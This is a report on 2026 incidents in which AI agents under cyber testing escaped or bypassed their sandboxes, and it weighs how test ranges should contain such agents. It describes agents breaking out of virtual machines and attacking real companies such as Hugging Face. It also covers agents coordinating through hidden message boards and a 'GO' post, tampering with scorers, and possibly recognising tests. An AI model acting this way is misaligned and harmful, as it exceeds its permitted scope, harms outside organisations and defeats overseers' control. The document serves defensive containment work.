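Irregular's test environment caused incidents at two more developers. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during capture-the-flag tests. One model had used a basic weakness to attack a real website whose name matched the fictional target, and had found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI's account does not name the website, so it is unclear whether it was the one that Opus 4.7 attacked.

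Meta, the owner of Facebook, disclosed a similar case on August 5. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter demanding an explanation from the company. There is little first-hand evidence. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, quotes a statement in which Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular and said that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta promised a report, which does not seem to have appeared.

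Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that Irregular's spokesperson, speaking to Reuters, blamed the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, and said the model had not broken out of a sandbox. The article also cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the model altered the victim's internal systems.

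The Moonshot case is more doubtful. Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi K3 model anyone can download and run, did not conduct the test. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* notes that the company did not immediately respond to Reuters. The account comes from Frontier Security, an American research company that tested the model with free sandbox software from AISI. Frontier said the model got out of the sandbox. The model did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

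AISI, which was not involved in the test, called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the software themselves. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier replied that it had not intentionally enabled internet access. Both statements could be true if the software allowed internet access by default. Frontier could then have left a connection open unintentionally, and the model would not have had to bypass any restriction to get online.

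On July 20, the day before disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described another incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. The company paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Broken, missing by mistake, or missing by choice

News reports tended to group these cases together as escapes, but only some agents had to defeat a boundary. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as the same failure would lead to the wrong remedies. The cases fall into three groups according to what happened to the outward boundary:

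| Case | What should have confined the agents | What happened to it | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A sandbox whose only outside service supplied packages | Broken | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
| OpenAI's post to GitHub | A sandbox | Broken, on the brief account available | OpenAI described it publicly |
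| Anthropic at Irregular | No internet connection | Missing by mistake | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| OpenAI at Irregular | No internet connection | Missing by mistake | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| Meta at Irregular | No internet connection | Missing by mistake | Not public |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | A sandbox that Frontier set up | Disputed, but probably missing by mistake | Frontier reported it |
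| AISI | Instructions about which systems to attack | No network boundary, by choice | AISI's monitoring noticed traffic through Tor |

Whether a boundary holds depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defence. OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package service knew about, so checking the settings beforehand would not have been enough. In Irregular's tests, checking whether the agents' machines could reach the internet could have revealed the open connection before the first run. AISI already knew the connection was there, and its mistake was to keep accepting a risk that it had judged tolerable with weaker models.

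A single case can involve more than one kind of failure. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the outward boundary, but the boundary between runs was largely missing by mistake, because the package service let agents see one another's activity. OpenAI had also deliberately given some training runs limited web access, which agents misused in May.

The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often test networks fail. The contractor Irregular built the test environments involved in at least six of the publicly reported incidents, four at Anthropic and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta. These were not independent failures, though they show how far one contractor's mistake can spread. There may also be undiscovered incidents, since Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

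### What this implies about military ranges

None of these incidents took place on an accredited military range. OpenAI used its own research environment, Irregular and Frontier Security are private companies, and AISI ran its ranges in a civilian research environment. So the incidents are not evidence that containment has failed on the National Cyber Range or a similar facility.

These failures are also not evidence that an accredited range would have contained the same agents. No public account describes a comparable test on such a range.

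These incidents make the lack of publicly known escapes from military ranges even less reassuring, because outsiders often don't notice an attack. Hugging Face noticed, as did the student who examined the malicious code on GitHub, but the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that a model had broken into their systems.

The incidents are more informative about design, because a military range can also have a shared package service, storage that outlasts a test, and a contractor who controls the connections. A properly maintained air gap would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face over the network, but not from finding one another through a package service that their enclaves shared.

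## What does testing an AI agent require that testing malware does not?

A worm's whole program is in the file that staff carry into the enclave. An AI agent's tools run commands inside the range, but the model that chooses those commands usually runs elsewhere, on large, specialized computers that are often in its developer's data centre. Testing an agent on an isolated range therefore requires either putting those computers inside the boundary or letting an inference link, which connects the tools to the model, cross it.

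### How an agent's parts exchange text

A program called a harness connects the model to the tools. It sends the model a task and a list of the tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the machines on a network. The harness runs the command inside the enclave, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the updated conversation to the model, which chooses the next command. This cycle can repeat thousands of times.

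AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a harness, the program that directs the model, which runs outside the sandbox and sends in only the commands the model requests. An agent that takes over the sandbox therefore finds neither the model nor the harness there. But the sandbox's output has to return to the harness, and AISI is preparing for agents that try to attack the harness's code from inside the sandbox.

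### Three places to put the model

After the attack on Hugging Face, Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts thought air-gapped test environments might be essential. With an air gap, the model has to run inside the facility, so staff must bring in its weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves) and the software to run them. The model's computers should be in a separate enclave, so that an agent attacking the test network can't easily reach them.

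The hardware needed to run a large model is expensive but not enormous. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, occupies a terabyte. A server with eight AI processors, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes, which leaves some room for the conversations in progress. Such a server can draw more than 10 kilowatts. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so a range might need several servers, especially to test many agents at once.

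The developer has to trust the range's operator with a copy of the weights. A patch can make a stolen exploit much less useful, but there is no equivalent for stolen weights.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can already download them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by mid-2026, attacked networks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A range could rehearse its procedures with an open-weight model, but it would still need the newest closed model to find out what that model can do.

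The weights can stay with the developer if the range uses a text-only relay, a small computer on the boundary that passes text between the harness and one model service and blocks everything else. A sandbox is not offline if its model service can reach the internet, as Prime Intellect, an AI company, found in an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The relay should therefore build each request itself, and the service should have web search and file fetching switched off.

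With an ordinary cloud connection, the range's firewall allows traffic to the model provider, and the harness uses the service as any customer would. This is the cheapest arrangement and gives access to the newest models, but it allows the most kinds of traffic. A rule that permits a large cloud company's addresses may also open a path to its file storage and other customers' machines.

| | Model inside the closed facility | Text-only relay | Ordinary cloud connection |
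|---|---|---|---|
| What can get out | Nothing by network if the air gap holds, but weights or secrets could leave on a drive | Anything that an agent can write as text, including passwords and attack code | The same, plus whole files and traffic to other services at the permitted addresses |
| What can get in | Whatever arrives with the weights, software and updates | Commands and code from the model, or from anyone who controls its computers | The same, plus material that the service fetches from the internet |
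| Who must trust whom | The developer trusts the range's operator with the weights | The developer keeps the weights, and the operator trusts the developer with the test's text | The developer may have to trust a cloud company with the weights, and the operator trusts both with the text |
| Hardware at the range | One or more AI servers, with power and cooling | A relay computer | An ordinary internet gateway |

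### How much text crosses the link?

One of AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt by an agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token of English averages about four characters, or four bytes:

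100,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 400 megabytes

That would fit on a CD. Spread over 24 hours, it averages 37 kilobits per second, which an old 56-kilobit telephone modem could carry.

The amount of new text is probably much smaller than the total, which counts repeated text, because harnesses commonly resend the entire conversation to the model at every step. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. Anthropic's list price for that model was $5 per million tokens of new input, 50 cents per million for input it had recently processed, and more than either for output. At those rates, no more than about 8 million of the tokens could have been new. A relay that kept the conversation on the model's side would carry at most about 31 megabytes.

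A slow link protects very large files. At 37 kilobits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take almost seven years to transfer. But it doesn't protect small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which fits in 64 characters. Malware can also be small. The Slammer worm, which infected about 75,000 computers in 2003, was 376 bytes long, or roughly 500 characters as text. A 31-megabyte conversation could hold about 60,000 copies of it.

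A filter could look for known secrets and known malware, but an agent in an attack test is supposed to write new attack code, and the model has to read whatever the range's machines display. Staff can't reduce this exchange to a rigid format, as they could with the four-column log of a worm's spread. Even a filter that understood every command could miss a hidden message. If an agent issued 10,000 commands and could write each in two equally sensible ways, its choices could carry 10,000 bits, enough for 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

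Incoming text is also dangerous because the harness acts on it. Anyone who took over the model's computers, or altered its replies on the way, could run commands inside the range. A one-way link can't prevent this because the model and the tools both have to send and receive. The computers at the far end of a relay therefore need approval to handle the same secrets as the range, and protection against anything the range might send them.

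### Software from a frozen copy

AISI notes that it is hard to predict which tools an agent will need. Malware may download another component, but an agent may need a programming library, its documentation, and a different library if the first one fails. A service that fetches these on request, as OpenAI's did, gives every enclave an indirect path to the internet. Even a request for a package that doesn't exist can carry information out in the package's name.

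A frozen copy of the packages and documents removes that path. Before the test, staff choose and download them, check them, record their hashes and place them in a store inside the range. The store never contacts the original source. *Agent Sandboxing*, published by OpenHands, a company that sells agent software, recommends a private store that contains only the packages a test needs and makes no outside lookups. According to its incident report, OpenAI now bars its high-risk research from direct or indirect internet access and permits only a service that supplies stored internet content.

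Choosing the contents takes some work because one package may depend on dozens of others. Staff could rehearse the task with a weaker model, list the requests that fail, and add whatever seems reasonable before the real test. They should also remove published solutions to the task.

An incomplete store can make an escape attempt more likely, as OpenAI's accidentally impossible tasks did in May. Designers should confirm that the agent can complete the task with what is in the store, or tell it that it may report failure.

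The store must also be read-only for the agents. A rule against uploading files isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents later wrote messages in folder names. Giving each enclave its own copy, which staff discard afterwards, limits the damage if an agent finds another place to write.

### Ten attempts with no shared memory

A worm often behaves much the same way each time testers restart it under identical conditions, but an AI agent can take quite different routes through the same task because models usually choose their words partly at random. AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide (26 to 88 percent for Mythos Preview and 7 to 65 percent for GPT-5.5), so these results alone don't firmly establish which model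 is better.

The attempts also have to be long. About 8 percent of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. If the third agent finds an administrator's password and leaves it where later agents can read it, the remaining seven attempts no longer measure whether an agent can find the password. Shared notes also make containment harder, because an agent that discovers a weakness in the boundary can tell other agents about it.

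Malware cleaning methods may not remove such notes. In May, one of OpenAI's agents wrote a text file to ask whether anyone had a missing database, and a malware scanner is not designed to flag a file like that. An extra user account can look equally ordinary. In June, an agent created a lasting account on OpenAI's package service, and responders found it nine days later.

The simplest remedy is to start every attempt from a clean master copy, give it its own machines, accounts, credentials and package store, and destroy them all when the attempt ends. Staff can keep the logs on a system that no agent can reach. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. Separate credentials also let staff trace each action to the attempt that made it.

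Staff can test whether attempts are isolated from each other by hiding a different random word in each attempt's files and searching the other attempts' transcripts for it. If a word from the third attempt appears in the seventh attempt's transcript, information has leaked between attempts. Finding none of the words is weaker evidence of isolation, since an agent may have passed on something else.

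The model can also carry information from one attempt to the next. Some services can store information between conversations, and operators should switch this feature off. Resetting the range also can't erase behavior learned in training, which is stored in the model's weights. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been in training while agents could use OpenAI's package service as a message board. OpenAI found that the sharing of unintended data between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. For a fair comparison, the developer should use one fixed version of the weights for all ten attempts and keep their transcripts out of training until the tests are over.

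Even a developer that tries to separate its runs may miss a channel between them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes new offline environments that the company attacked with its strongest models. It reports that the models communicated across isolated tasks, escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet.

### An attacker that looks for unplanned routes

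Malware mostly tries the routes its author gave it, unless a person is controlling it. An agent can read an error message, guess how a system works and try something nobody planned. In an AISI experiment, a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' work and data. The route combined five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

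On a range, a neighbouring enclave corresponds to another user's work, and the range control system corresponds to the shared system. Rosenstein and Corvese proposed reviewing the control software one small action at a time, but this could miss a harmful combination of actions that are each correct. Their assumption that attackers already control every enclave is well suited to testing agents. A range that instead relies on attackers not knowing its layout is much weaker against agents, which can explore it persistently and with little effort.

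Agent tests also add a target for attack, the scorer, which is the program that decides whether the agent has succeeded. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the scorer by inserting code into its container, although OpenAI found no case in which they altered the logs its graders and monitors used. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of weaknesses in agent tests, recommends running the scorer outside the agent's machine, copying the agent's files out before inspecting them, and never executing text that the agent controls. On a range, the scorer should be behind the same kind of guard as the control system.

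Monitoring is harder when the agent's job is to attack. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) applies lessons from malware analysis to agents and recommends treating any probing of the test environment as a sign of risk. But an agent in an attack test has to probe its targets, so an alarm for all probing would sound constantly. Staff can instead list the machines in the exercise and raise an alarm only when an agent touches something else, such as the package store's administration page or the range control system.

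Aonzo and colleagues also warn that an agent may recognize a test and behave differently, much as some malware stays inactive in a virtual machine. A closed range with an old copy of the internet may be easy to recognize. They suggest testing with several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result. This could show whether a result depends on one setup, but the agent could still have recognized every version as a test.

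The range also needs a reliable way to stop an agent. Turning off the enclave stops a worm inside it, but an agent's harness running outside the enclave may restart the machines and continue. Staff also need to stop the harness, close the inference link and revoke the agent's credentials. The Australian guidance tells organizations to test their emergency shutdown and warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

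### Models on classified US networks

The US military already runs frontier models on closed networks. In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks handle Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

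By September, the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models on classified systems and replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon can therefore both install and replace models on its closed networks, which matters to range operators who want to test each new one.

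This is strong evidence that developers will let their models run on classified systems and that the government can provide enough hardware for some uses. The public accounts don't describe that hardware or its location. Secret data has to stay on approved systems, so the models almost certainly run on them, but those systems may be in a distant data centre that serves many users. A range that used them would still need an inference link, though the link would stay within classified networks. The link would also connect an attacking agent to a service that military staff rely on for real work. Separate servers for the range would avoid this but cost more.

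An attack test needs more than a working model, because the agent has to issue commands automatically, thousands of times, often with its usual safeguards reduced. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), it was unclear how the department would use the models on its classified networks. Accounts conflict on whether staff can build agents on its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. The War Department said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, but an official told Vincent in September that the platform had no interface for other programs and said, "I can't build agents". The department may be counting customized chat assistants as agents, and these would be of little use for an attack test.

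A civilian agency, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), comes closer to the necessary arrangement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. It does not say how many of these were classified, whether any agent attacked a live network, or who held the model weights.

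*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No public account describes an offensive agent running on a closed military range with its model inside the same boundary.

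## Which containment practices are adequate for offensive AI agents?

Containment is adequate for an offensive AI agent if it would hold even if the agent took control of any one part of it. From that part, the agent should be unable to reach the internet, other runs, later runs or the range control system. Containment also must not depend on the agent's restraint or its prompt. Rosenstein and Corvese partly applied this standard in 2012, when they assumed that attackers already controlled every enclave. But an agent that can find unknown flaws might also take over a firewall, a guard or a package store.

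To apply this test, designers list the parts of the boundary, suppose that the agent controls each one in turn, and work out what it could reach next. OpenAI's environment in July had at least three parts: the sandbox, the network controls around it, and the package service. OpenAI reported that on July 9 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls stopped it, so it was still contained after its sandbox failed. The agent then went through the package service, which had its own internet connection. A designer who assumed that the package service was compromised would have found little behind it to stop an agent.

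Two layers count as separate only if no single flaw or password opens both. Two firewalls that run the same software under the same administrator account count as one layer. A configuration mistake counts as a flaw, because a wrongly configured layer protects no better than a broken one. The test environments that Irregular built depended on one setting, so they would have failed this test before any agent ran.

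This test is only a minimum, since an agent that breaks one part may go on to break the next. Suppose a boundary has two independent layers, and an agent can break each one in 1 run out of 1,000. If the runs are separate, an agent gets through both layers in about one run in a million, and 10,000 runs carry a 1 percent risk of an escape. If agents can leave notes for one another, the first agent to break the inner layer can tell the others how. The others then only have to break the outer layer, and an escape somewhere in the 10,000 runs is almost certain. A second layer therefore adds much less protection unless the range also keeps the runs separate.

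### Why restraint and prompts don't count

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a few OpenAI agents recognized that others were attacking a real company and declined to join in. Another agent paused because it reasoned that running code on Hugging Face's servers was probably unauthorized. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

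Better instructions help a great deal. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the prompt and harness from its coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems by more than 99 percent. But developers run these tests thousands of times. If one run in ten had attacked such systems before, a 99 percent reduction would still leave about ten attacks in 10,000 runs.

Newer models are not reliably more restrained. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. Mythos 5 attempted one in July.

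A good prompt still helps, because it reduces the number of attacks the boundary must withstand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be wrong. Under DETER's two-constraint method, such an instruction would count only as belief, the weakest reason to trust a limit.

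### What evaluators changed after the summer

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. It promised three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designed its tests and their environments. It worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority. On October 1, about nine weeks after it discovered the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work.

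OpenAI's plan comes closest to meeting the test of adequacy. It aims to prevent the compromise of one workload or supporting service from giving access, by itself, to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines. Network controls surround that code both at the sandbox and in the wider group of servers. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

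The virtual machines would not be enough alone. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits who concluded, after an experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent. The tester found "simply too much attack surface", meaning too many features that might contain a usable flaw. Even giving the virtual machine a display increased the attack surface. In October, OpenAI reported that its strongest models had escaped from hardened virtual machines in its own tests. The network layers therefore have to be designed on the assumption that the sandbox has already failed.

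OpenAI also changed who gets an alert and what they must do about it. The company monitors models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run that staff allowed to continue on June 27. But the rule is too slow for some attacks. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious package reached real systems within about an hour.

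OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had refined its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors may not catch a different kind of attack as early.

Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In spring 2026, the company had begun a large effort to secure its own systems, which included blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moving about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors, so blocking traffic on Anthropic's own network did not close the open connection at Irregular.

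By August 31, Anthropic had added a classifier that monitors its internal cyber tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these led to a break-in on outside systems.

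Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of rules. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and testers should check this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle. Before the test, they should have the model try to escape without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, they should do this inside a second sandbox in case the model ignores those instructions. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes outside it.

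| | Finished or in force | In progress or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 26 | A ban on direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, which may use only stored internet content; a requirement for virtual machines and two network layers; mandatory monitoring of tool-using tests and training for its stronger models | Tighter limits on other outgoing traffic; replacement or isolation of weak shared services; rapid shutdown across the company; automatic termination if staff don't respond |
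| Anthropic, August 31 | Automatic blocking in internal cyber tests; stronger sandboxes for the riskiest of them; rules for outside testers | Repairs to the configuration mistakes; further attempts to break its own virtual machines; review of training environments that remained paused; controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections |
| AISI, October 1 | The three changes it had promised | Later phases of the work, and the evaluations it had not yet resumed |

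OpenAI's report lists all its measures as "changes made", but describes several as unfinished, including rapid shutdown. The company was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or task. Until that tool works, staff may need time to find every machine running a test after they know they should stop it.

### Range practices against the three kinds of failure

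The table below estimates what eight practices from cyber ranges would have done where the outward boundary was broken (OpenAI), missing by mistake (Irregular's tests) or missing by choice (AISI). "Prevented" means the practice alone would probably have kept the agents from attacking outsiders by the route they used. "Limited" means it would have reduced the damage, and "missed" means it would have made little difference.

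| Practice | Broken (OpenAI) | Missing by mistake (Irregular) | Missing by choice (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Prevented, though agents could still have shared notes inside | Prevented, if someone had checked that it was real | Prevented, at the cost of live internet access |
| Independent network enforcement | Limited, and only if it also covered the package service | Prevented, if a different team ran it | Limited, because agents misused a site they also needed for tools |
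| No shared services | Prevented | Missed | Missed, because public websites could serve the same purpose |
| Guarded range control system | Limited: it would have protected OpenAI's servers but not Hugging Face | Missed | Missed |
| Rebuilding between runs | Limited | Missed | Missed, because the leftovers were on public websites |
| Pre-run checks of egress | Missed | Prevented | Missed, because staff knew about the connection |
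| Live monitoring | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Authority to stop | Limited | Missed, because nobody knew there was anything to stop | Limited |

Full isolation is hard to place in the second column because the Irregular tests were already supposed to be isolated, and deciding to isolate a test doesn't guarantee that it is isolated. Mistakes are easier to see with a physical air gap, where staff can look for a cable, than in a cloud account, where a wrong setting looks like any other. Even with a physical gap, somebody should try to send harmless traffic out before each run. Anthropic's rule requires a check before each evaluation, but an evaluation may include thousands of runs, and a setting can change between runs.

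Independent network enforcement is not rated "prevented" in the first column, even though a second firewall would not share the sandbox's flaws. OpenAI's network controls outside the sandbox worked, but they allowed traffic to the package service, and nothing sufficiently restricted what that service then sent out. A second layer around the service, limited to the few addresses that supply packages, would have made the attack much harder but might not have stopped it, because agents can use a permitted website to reach a forbidden one. On May 26, in an unrelated run, an OpenAI agent built a small relay of this kind on Hugging Face.

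At AISI, the second layer could have blocked Tor and every site not needed for the test. But GitHub, where the agent tried to add malicious code to someone else's project, would probably have been on the approved list, because attackers download many of their tools from it. A filter that allowed downloads but not logins or uploads would have stopped that attempt, although an agent could still send information out in the addresses it requested.

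Removing shared services is rated "prevented" at OpenAI because the main message board and the route to the internet both used the package service. The agents might eventually have found another way out, but the network controls had stopped the agent that tried to leave directly, which is some evidence that the package service was the weakest point.

OpenAI reported that its staff rebuilt the package service in early July, which erased the message board, but that by July 8 agents had a new board and internet access again. Rebuilding removed what earlier agents had left but did not change the design that had let them in. It also can't separate agents running at the same time.

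Staff need both timely alerts and the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's staff had an alert in June but let the run continue. AISI's staff noticed the problem late, although they then acted quickly. People also tend to discount warnings that are often false. Reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. An automatic stop triggered by any of a few unmistakable events, such as traffic outside the approved destinations, would remove the need for that judgement. This would waste some computing time, but staff could restart the run after checking.

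Full isolation is the only practice in the table that prevents all three kinds of failure, but it does not keep one run from helping another. A reasonable minimum is to block all outgoing traffic at two independent layers, give each run its own copy of every service, check egress before the run starts, include an automatic stop, and guard the range control system.

### The dispute over air gaps

The incidents support the security experts who told Alspach that air-gapped testing might be essential. Software boundaries contain flaws, and the agents under test are unusually good at finding them. An air gap leaves no firewall for the agent to attack, so unknown firewall flaws do not matter. It is also much easier to verify that there is no connection than to verify that a complicated one works correctly.

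The main argument for internet access is realism, which was also AISI's original reason for allowing it. A live connection lets an agent read about a flaw published yesterday or find a password left in public. The attack on Hugging Face depended partly on passwords of this kind. Tests on a closed range with an old copy of the internet could underestimate what such an agent can do, and a developer might then release the model with too few safeguards.

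Much of this realism is available without a live connection. Testers can add recent vulnerability reports to the stored copy and plant false passwords for the agent to find. They can also simulate the outside world. By late September, AISI was measuring unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Anthropic went further in an experiment on a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. A second model generated the result of every command, so the first model had no real network to attack.

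A simulated network is very safe, but it cannot show whether an exploit works, because no real program receives it. Imitation malware has the same weakness. A closed range with real software is better for measuring technical skill, while simulations are more useful for finding out whether a model will attack someone it has been told to leave alone.

The other objections to air gaps are practical. A closed test takes longer to prepare and delays results when a developer is waiting to release a model. The developer also has to allow its model weights into the facility or run the facility itself. If only a few government sites can hold the newest weights, small independent evaluators may lose access to the models that most need testing.

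Testing on a classified range could also limit outside scrutiny, because reviewers would need clearances and officials might keep the results secret. By contrast, AISI published its incident report a week after it discovered the problem, and METR's reviewers could examine the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. The limits on scrutiny come from classification, not the air gap. A company or a civilian agency could run an unclassified closed facility, admit outside reviewers and publish the number of attempted escapes. The reviewers could read the logs inside the facility, which would avoid creating a new connection.

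A compromise is to allow only the inference link, which connects the agent to the computers running its model, as Anthropic's default does. This is adequate only if an agent that takes over the link still faces another boundary. Cutting the model's computers off from the internet is one way to provide that boundary, because the link then joins two parts of one closed system.

Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. It will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. This exception is inadequate for an agent without its usual safeguards, because monitoring would be the only protection for outsiders and would have to detect every harmful action in time to stop it.

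### Isolation that depends on the agent

An air gap for every AI test would be wasteful. An agent that cannot exploit a simple flaw does not need a secure building. The organizations involved in the incidents have begun to scale their precautions, but they use different criteria.

OpenAI's monitoring requirement depends on a model's capability. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For models in its stronger Astra class, the requirement covers all work with tools. Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply to cyber evaluations of models with reduced safeguards. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, and on tests with safeguards reduced or disabled.

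A combined scale might look like this:

| What is under test | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|
| An agent with its usual safeguards, which has failed to break out of a sandbox in thorough tests | A virtual machine, with a separately managed firewall that allows only approved destinations |
| An agent with reduced safeguards, which can exploit known flaws but has not found new ones | No internet access, two independent network layers, separate copies of all services for each run, and a link only to the model |
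| An agent with reduced safeguards, which can find new flaws or whose abilities nobody has measured | The same protections on dedicated physical machines, with the model inside the facility or on computers that are also cut off from the internet |

AISI's July test would have been in the bottom row, because Mythos 5 was a highly capable model running without its cyber classifiers. The scale would therefore have prohibited a live connection. The ExploitGym runs at OpenAI would also have been in the bottom row, so OpenAI would have had to remove the package service. Irregular's tests would have been barred from internet access under either of the lower rows. They were already required to have none, so the scale would have helped only if somebody had checked the connection.

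OpenAI's incidents in May occurred during ordinary training tasks, so a rule that applied only to cyber tests would not have covered them. An agent's capability is therefore a better criterion for containment than the subject of its task, because an agent that can find new flaws may use that ability on any task it can't complete by permitted means.

A new model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it, so even the first test needs isolation. The safest approach is to start every new model in the strictest environment and relax the restrictions only after it has failed to escape despite serious effort. A model should stay in that environment throughout training, because its abilities change from week to week.

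The amount of computing a test allows also affects the risk. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they spent more effort on reasoning. A model that appears harmless in a short test might escape in a longer one. Testers should assess it with at least as much computing as the real evaluation will allow, and reassess it if they raise that limit.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. AISI has found that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling time is shrinking. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which had no planted flaws. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". A rating should therefore expire after a few months, or as soon as a stronger model becomes available.

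In practice, the scale would put nearly all frontier models with reduced safeguards in closed environments, much as supporters of air gaps want. Older models and ordinary product tests could continue with less expensive precautions. However, evaluators could no longer use the live internet to test the models whose behaviour on it they most want to understand.

A range that holds secrets may need stricter isolation than the agent's ability alone would require. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an open-source agent inside a sandbox worked out the name of the organization testing it, the identity of a human operator, and a timeline of some of the organization's research, even though AISI had tried to prevent this. On a military range, an agent could gather similar details about a classified system and would send them to its model over the inference link. If the target is secret,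 even a weak agent should therefore use a model inside the classified boundary.

### What governments require

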